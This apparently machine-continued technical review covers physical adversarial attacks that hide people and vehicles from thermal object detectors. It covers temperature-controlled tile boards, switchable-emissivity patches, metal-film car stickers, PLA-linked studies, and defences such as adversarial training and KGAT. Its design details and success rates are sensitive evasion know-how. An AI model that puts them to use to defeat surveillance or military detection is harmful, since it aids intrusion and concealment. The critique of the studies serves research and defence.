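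These transfer rates overstate the attack's success because the researchers tested only images that had already fooled the first detector, so 32.4% is not the chance that a wearer goes undetected. The blocks fooled YOLOv3 in 49.2% of cases, and 32.4% of those also fooled Faster R-CNN, which is 16% of the total. That 16% is a minimum, since some of the untested images might also have fooled Faster R-CNN.

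The same selection probably explains a strange result for UPPA. The pattern designed on DETR had an ASR of only 20.2% against DETR but 90% against Mask R-CNN. The percentages for that pattern match fractions of 20 images or fewer. About 20 images would have fooled DETR, and those may have been the easiest images to attack. A pattern designed on YOLOv3 fooled DETR in only 14.3% of cases.

An attack can use one pattern for everybody with or without access to the detector's internals, and the white-box Tsinghua designs already did so. *Thermal Topology Collapse* nevertheless lists the bulb board and the clothing as tuned to individual images and calls UPPA the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors. UPPA may be the first developed using only the detector's scores, although the published algorithm for HOTCOLD Block also processes a whole set of images and returns a single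 layout.

An intruder facing an unfamiliar camera would need a pattern that works both on a new person and against an unseen detector. The closest test of this is the physical transfer trial of the infrared grid, which was again limited to images that had already fooled YOLOv3. Averaged over the 72 combinations of distance and angle, the grid fooled Faster R-CNN in about 34% of those images. Against DETR, it failed completely in 27 of the combinations. Against RetinaNet, it had no effect in 57 of the 60 combinations at 7 metres or more. The curves, by contrast, fooled RetinaNet in at least 56% of such images at every distance, so one pattern's success against an unseen detector is a poor guide to how another pattern will perform.

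## What changes when the heat pattern can be adjusted?

An attacker can correct an adjustable heat pattern when it drifts and replace it when the surroundings change. Two Chinese groups have built devices that allow this. Li and colleagues at Xidian University made a board whose cells heat or cool to a set temperature, and Chen and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology made a patch whose cells change their emissivity. Both devices made YOLOv5 miss people in physical trials. Outdoors, switching the emissivity patch between two patterns helped somewhat, but a fixed patch of foil and tape did about as well. Neither device senses its surroundings and selects a pattern automatically.

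### Why fixed patterns drift

Insulation only slows heat, so body heat passes through a piece of aerogel and warms its outer face until that face loses heat to the air as fast as it receives it from the body. The effect is modest with good insulation. The Tsinghua group's 2026 coat lost about five percentage points of ASR in five hours. Li and colleagues say that warming and cooling pastes cannot keep their thermal properties for long, though they give no figure. The Tsinghua bulb board had power but no temperature feedback.

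A fixed pattern can lose its contrast when the surroundings change. Ordinary thermal camouflage tries to match an object's radiation temperature to the background. *Thermal camouflage based on the phase-changing material GST* defines radiation temperature as the temperature of a black body that would emit the same radiation. The review *Recent Advances in Graphene Adaptive Thermal Camouflage Devices* points out that a coating of fixed emissivity achieves this match at only one background temperature. An adversarial pattern needs contrast, which is less demanding than a match, but it becomes less effective as the contrast fades. In software tests by Chen and colleagues, a patch with black cells had an ASR of 82%, while one with light grey cells, close to the grey of the background, had an ASR of 35%.

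### A board of small heat pumps

The Xidian board, AdvDisplay, consists of thermoelectric coolers, flat tiles in which an electric current carries heat from one face to the other. Reversing the current reverses the heat flow, so the same tile can look dark or bright to a thermal camera. The board has 81 tiles in a square about 36 centimetres wide, and each can hold any temperature from 20 to 50 °C.

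Sensors measure the tiles' temperatures, and a controller sets the current from the error e, the difference between the target and the measured temperature:

u(t) = K_p · e(t) + K_i · ∫ e(τ) dτ + K_d · de(t)/dt

PID control, which is standard in industry, uses three terms to set how strongly a tile is cooled. Suppose a tile should be at 20 °C but is at 23 °C. The first term cools it strongly at first, then less as the error shrinks. On its own, this term might leave the tile at 20.5 °C, because heat keeps leaking in. The second term adds up past errors and increases the cooling until the last half degree is gone. The third responds to how quickly the error is changing and prevents the tile from overshooting.

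Li and colleagues find a pattern with a black-box evolutionary search. It draws random sets of 81 temperatures, keeps the best and draws the next sets from a distribution centred on them. The search minimises the detector's score and two penalties. One penalty grows with the temperature difference between neighbouring tiles, since heat flowing between them would blur the pattern. The other grows with each tile's difference from the air temperature, since maintaining that difference takes power.

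The penalties make the board more practical but less effective. With the detector's score as the only goal, the pattern had a digital ASR of 59.6% and needed 254 watts. Adding the blurring penalty lowered the ASR to 56.7% and raised the power to 268 watts. With both penalties, the ASR was 48.2% and the power was 196 watts. The total drop in ASR is almost a fifth of the original rate, though Li and colleagues call it slight.

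In software, the final pattern lowered YOLOv5's AP from 100% to 41.2%, while random temperatures lowered it to 87.2%. The team's own versions of earlier attacks lowered it to 53.7% for the pastes, 64.1% for the Tsinghua aerogel pattern and 84.4% for the bulbs. The lead over the pastes may be smaller than it looks, because Wei and colleagues, who invented that attack, reported an AP of 43.0% on a very similar selection of images. The board's ASR was 48.2%, against 29.6% for random temperatures, which is a narrower gap than in AP.

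Li and colleagues argue that continuous temperature control allows patterns that two-level materials cannot produce, but they did not compare their board with the same board limited to two temperatures. Their results for different tile sizes suggest that the finer detail of smaller tiles adds little. A simulated board 36 centimetres wide had an ASR of 48.2% with 81 tiles and 52.7% with 144. At 24 centimetres, the ASR was 37.2% with 36 tiles and 39.8% with 144.

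In the physical trial, a volunteer held the board 2 metres from the camera, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 96.1%. The ASR stayed high when the volunteer turned by up to 30 degrees, but it was 12.1% lower outdoors. As the distance increased from 1 to 5 metres, it fell by more than half, to about 42%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the camera's low resolution, which blurred the tiles together.

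A second volunteer with empty hands served as the control. This shows that the detector was working, but a board this size hides much of the torso at 2 metres. The study reports no trial with the board switched off or set to random temperatures, although this would have been easy to test with an adjustable device.

The study also doesn't report any physical trial in which a pattern failed and a new one replaced it, although it presents reusability as one of its main advantages. Retraining YOLOv5 to resist the board's patterns gave the researchers a natural opportunity to load a new one. Feedback control keeps each tile at its target temperature, but a person still has to choose the targets. The temperature range is also limited. On a freezing night, even the coldest tile, at 20 °C, would look warmer than the outside of a coat.

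At 196 watts, the board would drain a 100 watt-hour battery in about half an hour. All that electricity ends up as heat, roughly as much as two resting people give off. The board has to shed this heat, so a camera behind or beside the carrier would probably detect it. The paper doesn't report the board's weight. A tiled panel held in front of the chest is also as conspicuous to passers-by as the bulbs were.

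### Changing the emissivity instead

A patch can also change its infrared appearance without changing temperature, by changing its emissivity, ε in the formula εσT⁴. Lowering the emissivity of a 30 °C surface from 0.80 to 0.48 reduces its emission from about 382 W/m² to 229 W/m².

Most of that difference never reaches the camera, because the surface reflects more when it emits less. If everything around it is at 20 °C, the surface reflects 84 W/m² in the first state and 217 W/m² in the second. Emitted and reflected radiation together total 466 and 447 W/m², so only 19 of the 153 W/m² remain as contrast between the two states.

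Salihoglu, Uzlu and colleagues (2018), in *Graphene Based Adaptive Thermal Camouflage*, give the resulting apparent temperature Tₐ. For a camera that assumes a perfect emitter, it is

Tₐ⁴ = εT⁴ + (1 − ε)T_b⁴

where T is the temperature of the surface and T_b that of the surroundings it reflects. The table applies this to the surface at 30 °C. The gap of 0.32 between the two emissivities is the one Chen and colleagues report for their device, though the values themselves are only an illustration.

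| Reflected surroundings | Appears at, ε = 0.80 | Appears at, ε = 0.48 | Low-emissivity cell looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 °C (clear night sky) | 20.7 °C | 3.7 °C | 17.0 °C colder |
| 20 °C | 28.1 °C | 24.9 °C | 3.2 °C colder |
| 30 °C | 30.0 °C | 30.0 °C | the same |
| 40 °C | 32.1 °C | 35.3 °C | 3.2 °C warmer |

The contrast is roughly the change in emissivity times the temperature difference between the surface and its surroundings. If the surface and surroundings are equally warm, the pattern vanishes, whatever the emissivities. If the surroundings are hotter, the pattern reverses and dark cells become bright. Reflecting only the night sky would be an extreme case, because a patch on a person's chest mostly reflects the ground and whatever is opposite.

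Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, a study led from Northwestern Polytechnical University, rely on emissivity for the opposite reason. They argue that a fixed mosaic of materials needs no adjustment because a change in T multiplies every material's emission by the same factor, so the pattern gets brighter or dimmer but keeps its relative contrast. This is correct for emission alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge reflection but leave it out of the formula because, they say, emission dominates when an object is warmer than its surroundings. The table shows that reflection can cancel most of the contrast even then.

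Their patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 53.5% to 59.0%, depending on the detector, across simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night. Random patches reached at most 1.4%. But the simulation computes the patch's infrared brightness with the emission-only formula, so it can't show whether the contrast would persist in real weather.

### Switching between field and city

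Chen and colleagues built their device, AdvDyn. Eleven of the 13 authors work at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA, and the other two at Xiangtan University in the same province. The military university's research fund supported the work. Chen and colleagues say AdvDyn improves the "battlefield survivability of military assets". The affiliations, funding and stated purpose make this much clearer evidence of military interest than the university papers with a line about surveillance. The trials, however, used people and publicly available detectors.

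The group began by observing that a patch works better in some scenery than in others. They made a fixed 48-cell patch from aluminium foil and insulating tape and attached it to people. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, its ASR was 94% indoors, 82% against vegetation and 53% against buildings. They explain that leaves fill the image with fine texture and buildings fill it with long edges, and that each competes with the patch for different parts of the network's attention. They therefore designed one pattern for fields and one for cities, and tested each in both settings.

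The switchable version is coarser. It has 24 cells, and a voltage changes the emissivity of each one separately.

| Patch | Pattern | ASR in the field | ASR in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil and tape | General | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Foil and tape | For fields | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| Foil and tape | For cities | 68.57% | 80.43% |
| Switchable | For fields | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Switchable | For cities | 68.63% | 56.25% |

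The foil results support the idea that a pattern's effectiveness depends on its surroundings. The pattern for fields lost 60 points when worn in town. With the switchable patch, choosing the right pattern made a difference of 14 points in the field and 15 in the city. Because the same patch covered the same area each time, these comparisons isolate the effect of the pattern better than most trials in the literature.

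A wearer who spent half the time in each setting and always switched patterns between them would go undetected in about 69% of images, compared with 62% for someone who kept either pattern throughout. The general foil patch, which is cheap and never changes, averages 68%, so switching gave no real advantage over it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that dynamic patches significantly outperform static ones, and their abstract reports an ASR of up to 91.55% for the dynamic patches. The nearest figure in their field and city results is 91.18%, which was for foil, while the switchable patch reached at most 82.35%.

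Its lower contrast probably explains much of the gap. Foil can have an emissivity below 0.1, so it differs far more from its surroundings than a cell that changes by 0.32. The group measured a difference of 2 to 3 °C between the dark and light cells, which by the rule of thumb means the device was about 6 to 9 °C warmer than what it reflected. Having fewer cells also weakens the attack. In software, a 24-cell pattern had an ASR seven points lower than one with 48.

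The test sets were apparently small. The four rates for the switchable patch each correspond to a whole number of images out of 51 in the field or 48 in the city. If those were the totals, the right pattern did better by seven images in each place, which is too few to be confident about the size of the benefit.

### Who chooses the pattern?

Chen and colleagues list automatic sensing and control as future work, so for now a person has to recognise the background and select the pattern. They report results for two types of background but don't report how air temperature, sun or rain affects them.

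Closed-loop adaptation exists in the laboratory, though for ordinary camouflage. Salihoglu and colleagues, most of them at Bilkent University in Turkey, put a graphene surface on a body at 40 °C and used a circuit to adjust its emissivity until it looked as warm as a nearby surface. When the nearby surface warmed or cooled, the device matched it within 5 seconds, over a range of 25 to 38 °C. A version with 25 separately controlled cells could display letters. The experiments did not include a detector. Matching one temperature is also simpler than choosing a pattern, which would require predicting how a network responds to the scene, possibly without prior access to that network.

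The heated T-shirt by Long and colleagues is even simpler, with only an on and an off state. Its black dye turns transparent between 28 and 32 °C, revealing a hidden pattern, which takes up to 50 seconds to appear. On a hot day, the cloth might get warm enough to reveal the pattern with the heaters off.

*Electrode Engineering for High‐Durability Variable‐Emissivity Devices Based on Reversible Copper Electrodeposition* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shares six authors with the AdvDyn paper. It describes devices in which a voltage deposits a thin copper film that reflects infrared, and the opposite voltage dissolves it. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they used the same design, but it gives an idea of what the laboratory can make. A rigid panel 10 centimetres wide switched in 8 seconds one way and 4 seconds the other, and lasted for more than 3,000 cycles. A flexible one, which would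 suit a moving body better, lasted for over 1,000 cycles but wrinkled and left copper residue.

That is enough cycles for someone who switches the pattern only when moving from the woods to the street. Contrast is the harder problem. In the 8 to 14 micrometre band, the flexible panel's emissivity changed by only 0.18, so on clothing 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, the cells would differ in apparent temperature by less than 2 °C. He and colleagues did their thermal cycling tests of the small rigid devices on a heating stage at 50 °C, where the same change in emissivity produces much stronger contrast than it would on a coat.

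## Can a vehicle be hidden from thermal detectors?

A vehicle can be hidden from thermal detectors at close range. In 2024 the Tsinghua group stuck pieces of aluminium film on two real cars, and Faster R-CNN missed the cars in 91% of images, compared with 6% when the film had random shapes. The other Chinese evidence on vehicles is more limited. The Beihang group apparently tested model cars. Of three recent studies of vehicles seen from drones, only one included flights over a real car.

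### How a car differs from a person

A car has some advantages over clothing as a surface for adversarial patterns. Its doors and roof don't fold or stretch, so a pattern keeps its shape, and they have room for large pieces. When the engine is running, parts of the body are also much warmer than the air, so metal film there has more contrast than it would on a coat.

Other differences between cars and people make cars harder to hide. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* points out that a car's engine is much hotter than the rest of it, while a person's temperature is fairly even. Tyres warm up as they roll. Glass blocks long-wave infrared, so a thermal camera records the window and not the driver behind it. A detector can therefore recognise a car by several bright and dark parts, and covering one leaves the others visible. A car's outline also looks very different from the front, the side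 and above, whereas a standing person has much the same upright shape from all sides.

Shapes that hide people from thermal detectors don't necessarily hide vehicles. Tiliwalidi and colleagues also tested their cold lines, triangles and ellipses on vehicle detectors in software. The ellipse had been very effective on pedestrians but did worst on vehicles, with an average attack success rate of 50.4%, compared with 77.4% for lines and 82.2% for triangles. Hu and Shi's cold curves averaged 42.5% across several vehicle detectors, although they had reached 95% on people with YOLOv3.

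### A thermal copy of a Mercedes

The Tsinghua group began by building a three-dimensional thermal model of a Mercedes-Benz A200L, chosen because one of the researchers owned one. The model's shape is a mesh, a surface made of many small flat faces. The group unfolded the mesh onto a plane and sorted its faces into areas such as the roof and doors. They then photographed the real car with a thermal camera while its engine was running, cut up the photographs and pasted the pieces onto the matching areas. The finished model shows realistic heat from any side, but its heat pattern is fixed, so the engine never cools and reflections on the bodywork don't move with the viewpoint.

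The design consists of five stickers for the doors, roof, bonnet and rear. The software doesn't draw their outlines directly. Each sticker starts as a three-dimensional blob, and the software casts the blob's shadow onto a plane, fills it with the grey value of the film and pastes it onto the car. The optimiser can change the shape of each blob, the angle of its shadow and the position of the sticker. It minimises

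L = L_det + w₁L_norm + w₂L_edge + w₃L_chamfer + w₄L_Laplace

where L_det is the detector's objectness score for the rendered car and the w's are fixed weights. The other terms keep the blob smooth, so that its shadow is easy to cut out. L_norm, for example, is the average of 1 − cos(α), where α is the angle between the directions in which two neighbouring faces point. It is 0 for a flat surface and 1 for a right-angled edge. L_edge favours short edges, L_chamfer keeps the blob close to a sphere, and L_Laplace evens out the position of each corner relative to its neighbours. The corners also can't move independently. A smaller set of control points pulls them along in groups, which prevents spikes.

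The search follows the gradient of the score through all these steps, while the software varies the viewpoint and distance and adds random errors in cutting, placement and grey level.

The group derived the flat pattern from a three-dimensional shape, hoping to find better patterns in a larger search space. But only the flat outline goes on the car, and a designer could draw any such outline directly. Working in three dimensions may still help the search, because the projection of a connected shape is always connected, so no extra penalty is needed to keep the pattern in one piece.

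In software, the stickers had an attack success rate of 96.31%. The Tsinghua group's adaptations of two Beihang methods reached 14.97% and 20.06%, about the same as random stickers at 18.26%. The group blames the constraints that the Beihang methods place on the outline. A likelier reason, which they mention elsewhere in the paper, is that those methods optimise a pattern for a single image, so there is no reason to expect it to work from the other side of the car.

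### What the film does to the image

The film has an emissivity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for the car's surface, so it mostly reflects its surroundings. If the bonnet is at 45 °C and everything around it is at 25 °C, Salihoglu and colleagues' formula gives an apparent temperature of 41 °C for the bare bonnet and 27 °C for the film.

The film can work on the roof without heat from the engine. If the roof is at 25 °C and reflects a clear sky at −30 °C, the bare surface appears at about 16 °C and the film at −23 °C. In an underground car park, a car that has cooled to the temperature of the walls and ceiling should show no pattern.

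### The trial on real cars

The group first tested the stickers on 1:24 scale models about 19 centimetres long. They heated the models with hot water and filmed them on a turntable from all sides and from above. They then filmed two real A200Ls, one black and one white, in car parks above and below ground on a sunny day at about 25 °C. They filmed the same car with the optimised stickers, with random stickers and with none. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) against Faster R-CNN at a confidence threshold of 0.6.

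| Test | Optimised stickers | Random stickers | No stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software model | 96.31% | 18.26% | 2.10% |
| Scale models | 84.86% | 35.37% | 19.08% |
| Real cars, engine running | 91.49% | 6.21% | 0.66% |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 88.42% | 5.72% | 1.86% |

The contrast with the random stickers is larger than in any of the clothing trials. With the engine running, the arrangement accounts for 85 of the 91 percentage points, so the metal film alone explains very little. The main uncertainty is whether the random stickers covered as much of the car, since the main paper gives no areas. The result was only about five points lower on a real car than in software, perhaps because a car door, unlike clothing, can't crease.

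The test conditions were narrow, though. Both cars were the model the group designed the stickers for. The 3,688 images came from about an hour of film, so many of them must be nearly identical. The paper doesn't state how far the camera was from the real cars or give separate rates for each angle and scene. It also counts a car as missed if the detector's box overlaps the car too little, although a badly placed box could still alert a guard.

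The group claims success over a whole hemisphere of viewpoints, but the camera in the real-car trial was only 1 to 2 metres high. At a height of 2 metres and a distance of 5 metres, it would be angled down at the roof by only 6 or 7 degrees. The evidence for steeper views comes from the scale models and from software tests, in which the group sampled directions from level to straight overhead at distances of 1 to 8 metres. In the software tests, the attack success rate was above 80% from most viewpoints but fell at a distance of 2 metres and at horizontal angles of 0 and 180 degrees.

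The stickers transferred to other detectors better than the early clothing did, although the group designed them using only Faster R-CNN. In software tests against six other detectors, the attack success rate ranged from 73.35% for Cascade R-CNN to 95.80% for SSD, with 83.83% for the transformer Deformable DETR. Covering the car accounts for more of the effect on some of these detectors than on others. YOLOv3, for example, missed the car half the time with random stickers and a quarter of the time with none.

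### Beihang's vehicle tests

In 2023, Wei and colleagues at Beihang tested their patch, a single cut piece of insulation, on a vehicle. They used Rotated Cascade R-CNN, a detector for aerial photographs that draws tilted boxes to fit vehicles parked at any angle. It missed the patched vehicle in 696 of 750 frames, or 92.8%. The detector found a second vehicle without a patch in the same picture, so it was working. But the group reports no test with a plain piece of insulation of the same size.

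The Beihang paper describes its target only as a "vehicle". According to the Tsinghua researchers, it was a model car, and the attack worked only within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, with the camera level with the car. That would be an unusual viewpoint for an aerial detector. Insulation changes the thermal image only if there is heat to block, and a model car has no engine. The Beihang paper doesn't give the vehicle's temperature.

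Wei and colleagues at Beihang later tested their combined visible and thermal patch on a vehicle, apparently a model again. They filmed 200 frames at each distance and ran YOLOv3 on them. The attack success rate fell from 96.5% at 1 metre to 83.5% at 5 metres, and from 93.5% straight ahead to about 81% at 30 degrees to either side. If the car was a model, 5 metres corresponds to a much longer distance for a full-sized car, but the paper gives no scale.

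Hu and Shi tested an eight-cornered cold patch behind a printed poster and reported an ASR of 100% against the thermal detector from five angles. They don't state the distance, the type of vehicle or the number of frames. One of their visible-light rates, 81.80%, would fit 9 images out of 11, so the trial may have been very small. In software, their thermal search needed about six queries per image. Almost any large patch apparently works, as with the cold ellipse on pedestrians, at least on the vehicles in their data, which were all at least 300 pixels wide.

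### Vehicles seen from drones

Three studies use DroneVehicle, a collection of 28,439 pairs of visible and thermal images that drones took by day and night. They are *CDUPatch*, by Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025); the emissivity study by Huang and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical; and the most recent, *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, by Zhu, Ming and colleagues at Beijing University of Technology (2026). All three try to defeat detection in both kinds of image.

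| Study | Source of the thermal pattern | ASR in software on DroneVehicle | Physical trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Colours that the sun heats unequally | 57.5–70.4% | Car filmed from drones |
| Huang and colleagues | Materials of different emissivity | 64.1–81.7% | None |
| Zhu, Ming and colleagues | Patch, plus a thermal image shifted by software | 64.2–87.0% | None |

Long and colleagues, three of the four at the Academy of Military Science, print a coloured pattern on a foam board. Dark colours absorb more sunlight and become warmer, so the printed pattern also appears in the thermal image. They describe the effect with

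T_surface = (αG / εσ + T_ambient⁴)^(1/4)

where G is the power of the sunlight per square metre and α is the share of it that the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. To design the pattern, they photographed printed colour gradients with both kinds of camera and trained a small network to predict the thermal grey value of each colour. The gradient from the thermal images can then pass back through this network to the colours.

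With 500 W/m² of sunlight, an air temperature of 20 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, the formula gives 84 °C for black and 38 °C for white. Real surfaces stay cooler because the air carries heat away, which the formula ignores. At night G is zero, so the formula gives air temperature for every colour. The team argues that sunlight is present in both sunny and cloudy weather, but it doesn't describe a night trial. A lightweight foam board would probably lose its thermal pattern soon after sunset, when a thermal camera becomes most useful.

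In the physical trial, the team laid the board on the roof of a car and filmed it from drones. The paper gives effective ranges of roughly 10 to 100 metres from all sides, but its evidence is mainly pictures, and it doesn't define "effective" or give a frame count. One comparison, labelled as real-world, puts the thermal ASR at 75.6% for the optimised board and between 4.6% and 10.9% for plain coloured ones. That 75.6% and the optimised board's 71.5% in visible light also appear among the software results on the team's own drone images, so they may not come from film of the actual board. The trial still shows that researchers employed by the PLA have tested a thermal pattern on a vehicle from the air. They name surveillance, border patrol, and search and rescue as uses.

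Huang and colleagues divide their patch like a dartboard, with each cell made of one of 26 industrial materials. An evolutionary search balances the attack success rate (ASR) against the patch's area and how much it stands out in visible light. Without position optimisation, the thermal ASR against YOLOv5 fell from 76.8% to 18.5%. Covering 10% of the vehicle had little effect, but the ASR exceeded 70% at 30% coverage and approached its ceiling at 50%. These figures depend on a simulation that ignores reflected radiation.

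The attack by Zhu, Ming and colleagues has the highest rates in the table, but no object attached to a car could fully reproduce it. Their software cuts the vehicle out of the thermal image, fills the hole with background and pastes the vehicle back in a slightly different place, so that the thermal image no longer matches the one from a second camera. They present this as a model of two cameras recording a moving scene at slightly different moments. An attacker would have to cause that mismatch or alter the images directly. Against COMO, a detector that combines both images, the camouflaged patch alone had an ASR of 44.2%, and adding the shift raised it to 60.2%. One of the nine authors works at an academy of CASIC, a state-owned missile manufacturer.

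### Military vehicles, engine heat and range

None of these studies reports a trial on a military vehicle, though a Chinese-language defence journal or unpublished work may describe one. A tank has tracks, heavy armour that cools slowly and a large hot exhaust, so the results for a small Mercedes can't be assumed to apply to it.

No study followed a vehicle with a running engine over time. The Tsinghua group compared a running engine only with one that had been off for an hour. The sun may also have kept the bodywork warm in the open air, and the paper doesn't separate the engine-off results above ground from those underground. Nobody reports how the stickers perform after a cold start, after a long drive or on a car that has stood in the shade overnight.

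The longest range in any of the physical trials is 100 metres, which Long and colleagues report for their drones. No published result covers ranges of several hundred metres or of kilometres, where a vehicle covers far fewer pixels.

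## Do filtering, retraining or a second camera protect the detector?

Retraining the detector on attacked images has protected it best so far. In a software test, retraining cut the attack success rate of UPPA, the cold-patch pattern from Karamay, from 86% to 28%. The rate was 37% when the researchers redesigned the pattern for the retrained detector. Filtering the image helps much less. Adding a second camera works well against an attacker who has prepared for only one. But clothing designed for both visible-light and thermal cameras hid its wearers from combined detectors in about three quarters of images.

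Most of these tests apply a pattern designed for an unprotected detector to a protected one. An attacker who learns of the protection can include it in the optimisation and design a new pattern, which researchers call an adaptive attack. A defence that has not been tested against an adaptive attack may be weaker than it looks.

### Filtering the image

A filter cleans the image before it reaches the detector. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with the average or middle value of its neighbours. Total variation minimisation produces an image that stays close to the original but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit squeezing rounds the grey values to fewer levels.

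These methods suit attacks made of fine noise, but thermal patterns are coarse. A 3 × 3 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the block around it, removes only the four corner pixels of a dark square 10 pixels wide. Rounding the grey values hardly affects a pattern with only two grey values.

Zhu and colleagues tested five defences in software against their 2022 aerogel clothing, using smoothing, total variation minimisation, adversarial training and combinations of these. The best defence, which the main paper doesn't identify, raised the AP of YOLOv3 from 12.3% to 36.8%. They counted the AP without the pattern as 100%, so this defence recovered a little over a quarter of the loss.

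Wei and colleagues at Beihang report that their single piece of insulation had a digital ASR of 93.6% with no defence, 85.6% after smoothing and 78.8% after adding random noise to the image. Simple adversarial training lowered it the most, to 64.6%. A filter that blurs a patch also blurs a distant pedestrian, but neither paper's main results show how the defences affected the detection of people without a pattern.

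Image restoration goes further and tries to replace the patch with what it covers. *Thermal Topology Collapse* reports that this lowered UPPA's ASR from 86.21% to 66.09% in a test with YOLOv3 and images from the MFNet data set. The method was "non-blind" inpainting, which normally means that the software is given the location of the damaged pixels. A security camera would have to find the patch first, so it would probably do worse. Even with the right location, the software has to estimate what the torso under the patch looked like. If it fills the gap with something like the background, it removes more of the person from the image.

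According to *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), standard filters perform poorly because they were not designed with infrared patches in mind. The paper proposes a defence for both visible and infrared images that uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators.

None of the reported filtering tests on these three attacks includes a pattern redesigned to survive the filter. Making one should not be hard. The attacker could pass every simulated image through the filter before the detector during optimisation, and smoothing is simple enough for the gradient to pass back through it. Random noise should not be a major obstacle either, because expectation over transformation already averages over it. The 66% for restoration and the 79% for random noise are therefore best treated as results against an attacker who doesn't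 know about the defence.

### Retraining on attacked images

Adversarial training turns the attack around. An attacker keeps the network's parameters θ fixed and changes the image until the network fails. A defender makes such images and then changes θ until the network can handle them:

minimise over θ: 𝔼 [ max L(f(x̃, θ), y) ], where the maximum is over all x̃ within ε of x

Here x is a training image, y contains the correct boxes and labels, L measures the detector's error, and ε limits how far the altered image x̃ may differ from x. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. The full version repeats both steps throughout training, so the attacks are always designed for the network's current state.

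The UPPA team used a simpler version, retraining YOLOv3 on attacked and clean images mixed in a ratio of 5 to 1. This cut the original pattern's ASR from 86.21% to 28.16%. The team then searched for a new pattern using the retrained detector. The new pattern raised the ASR to 36.89%, recovering only about 9 of the 58 percentage points lost. This is the clearest adaptive test of any defence against a thermal patch.

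The test was not very demanding, though. The search used a swarm of 50 candidates for 10 rounds, a method that had only slightly outperformed random search on the original detector. An attacker with access to the gradient might do better. The study also doesn't report how well the retrained detector finds people without patches, or test it against other attacks, such as aerogel or heated clothing. A network retrained on one family of curved cold blocks may not detect a person behind a different shape.

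*Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) offers a possible answer to that last problem. Its method, patch-based occlusion-aware detection, adds random patches to training images and trains the detector to find both people and patches. The abstract reports that this worked against patch attacks not in the training data and improved precision even on clean images. Detecting the patch could also be useful in itself, because a guard could investigate an unexplained cold shape.

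### Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training

The most developed Chinese defence is Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training (KGAT), which Zhao and colleagues at Beihang published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in May 2026. It adds one physical regularity to adversarial training, namely that classes such as cars and people mostly keep their order of brightness when the weather changes.

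Small alterations rarely change which objects are brighter. Zhao and colleagues let the attack change each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 grey levels. If the people in an image have an average grey value of 170 and the cars 140, the attack can bring the averages no closer than 162 and 148, which leaves the people brighter.

During training, the software first alters a batch of images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes ten small steps in the direction that most increases the detector's error. The detector then draws its boxes on the altered images. For each class, such as person or car, the software calculates the average grey value inside those boxes and ranks the classes from dark to bright. It compares this ranking with the one from the correct boxes, using Spearman's rank correlation:

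ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / [K(K² − 1)]

K is the number of classes and dₖ is the difference between the two ranks of class k. Suppose the correct order is background, truck, car, person. Then ρ is 1 if the detector's boxes produce the same order, 0.8 if they are placed so badly that car and person swap, and −1 if the order is reversed.

Zhao and colleagues could not simply add 1 − ρ to the loss. Ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no gradient. Instead, ρ determines how much each image counts:

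L = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ · Lᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 − ln(0.5ρᵢ + 1)

Lᵢ is the ordinary detection error for image i. The weight wᵢ is 0.59 when the order is right, 0.66 after the single swap and 1.69 when the order is reversed, so training concentrates on the images where the order is wrong.

The second weight, vᵢ, depends on how reliable the order is. If cars are brighter than people in 90 out of 100 images and darker in 10, the stability of that pair is (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8. If each is brighter equally often, the stability is 0. Images with stable pairs count slightly more, but vᵢ ranges only from about 0.95 to 1.06, so it has much less influence than wᵢ.

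KGAT changes only the training, which takes about 4% longer. The finished detector runs at the same speed as one trained without KGAT, and it doesn't check temperatures or apply a rule that people are warmer than trucks.

The physics may not explain the benefit. A wrong heat order is also a sign that the detector has done badly on an image, and giving difficult images more weight could help by itself. KGAT did better than an earlier method that weights the training by class, but Zhao and colleagues report no run with a shuffled heat order, which would separate the two explanations.

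### What KGAT achieves

Zhao and colleagues tested four general detectors on three data sets (M3FD, FLIR-ADAS and KAIST) and two detectors designed for infrared images, EFLNet and InfMAE, on M3FD only. The table gives the M3FD results as mean AP across the six classes. "Attacked" refers to a PGD attack that targets both the labels and the positions of the boxes. SALC is an earlier adversarial training method, to which the team added KGAT.

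| Detector | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | SALC, clean | SALC, attacked | SALC with KGAT, clean | SALC with KGAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 71.3% | 8.9% | 66.4% | 36.3% | 68.5% | 37.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.3% | 13.8% | 67.6% | 56.7% | 72.4% | 61.9% |
| YOLOv8 | 81.6% | 11.8% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 73.9% | 69.9% |
| DINO | 86.9% | 15.3% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 81.6% | 69.8% |
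| EFLNet | 88.1% | 6.4% | 80.2% | 63.6% | 82.6% | 66.1% |
| InfMAE | 84.7% | 12.7% | 76.3% | 67.1% | 80.4% | 68.9% |

Adversarial training itself provides most of the protection. For YOLOv8, SALC raised the score under attack by about 50 points, and KGAT added another 9. Across all 14 combinations of detector and data set, KGAT scored 0.8 to 8.6 points higher than SALC under this attack. On FLIR-ADAS and KAIST, the attacked detectors scored between 35% and 70%.

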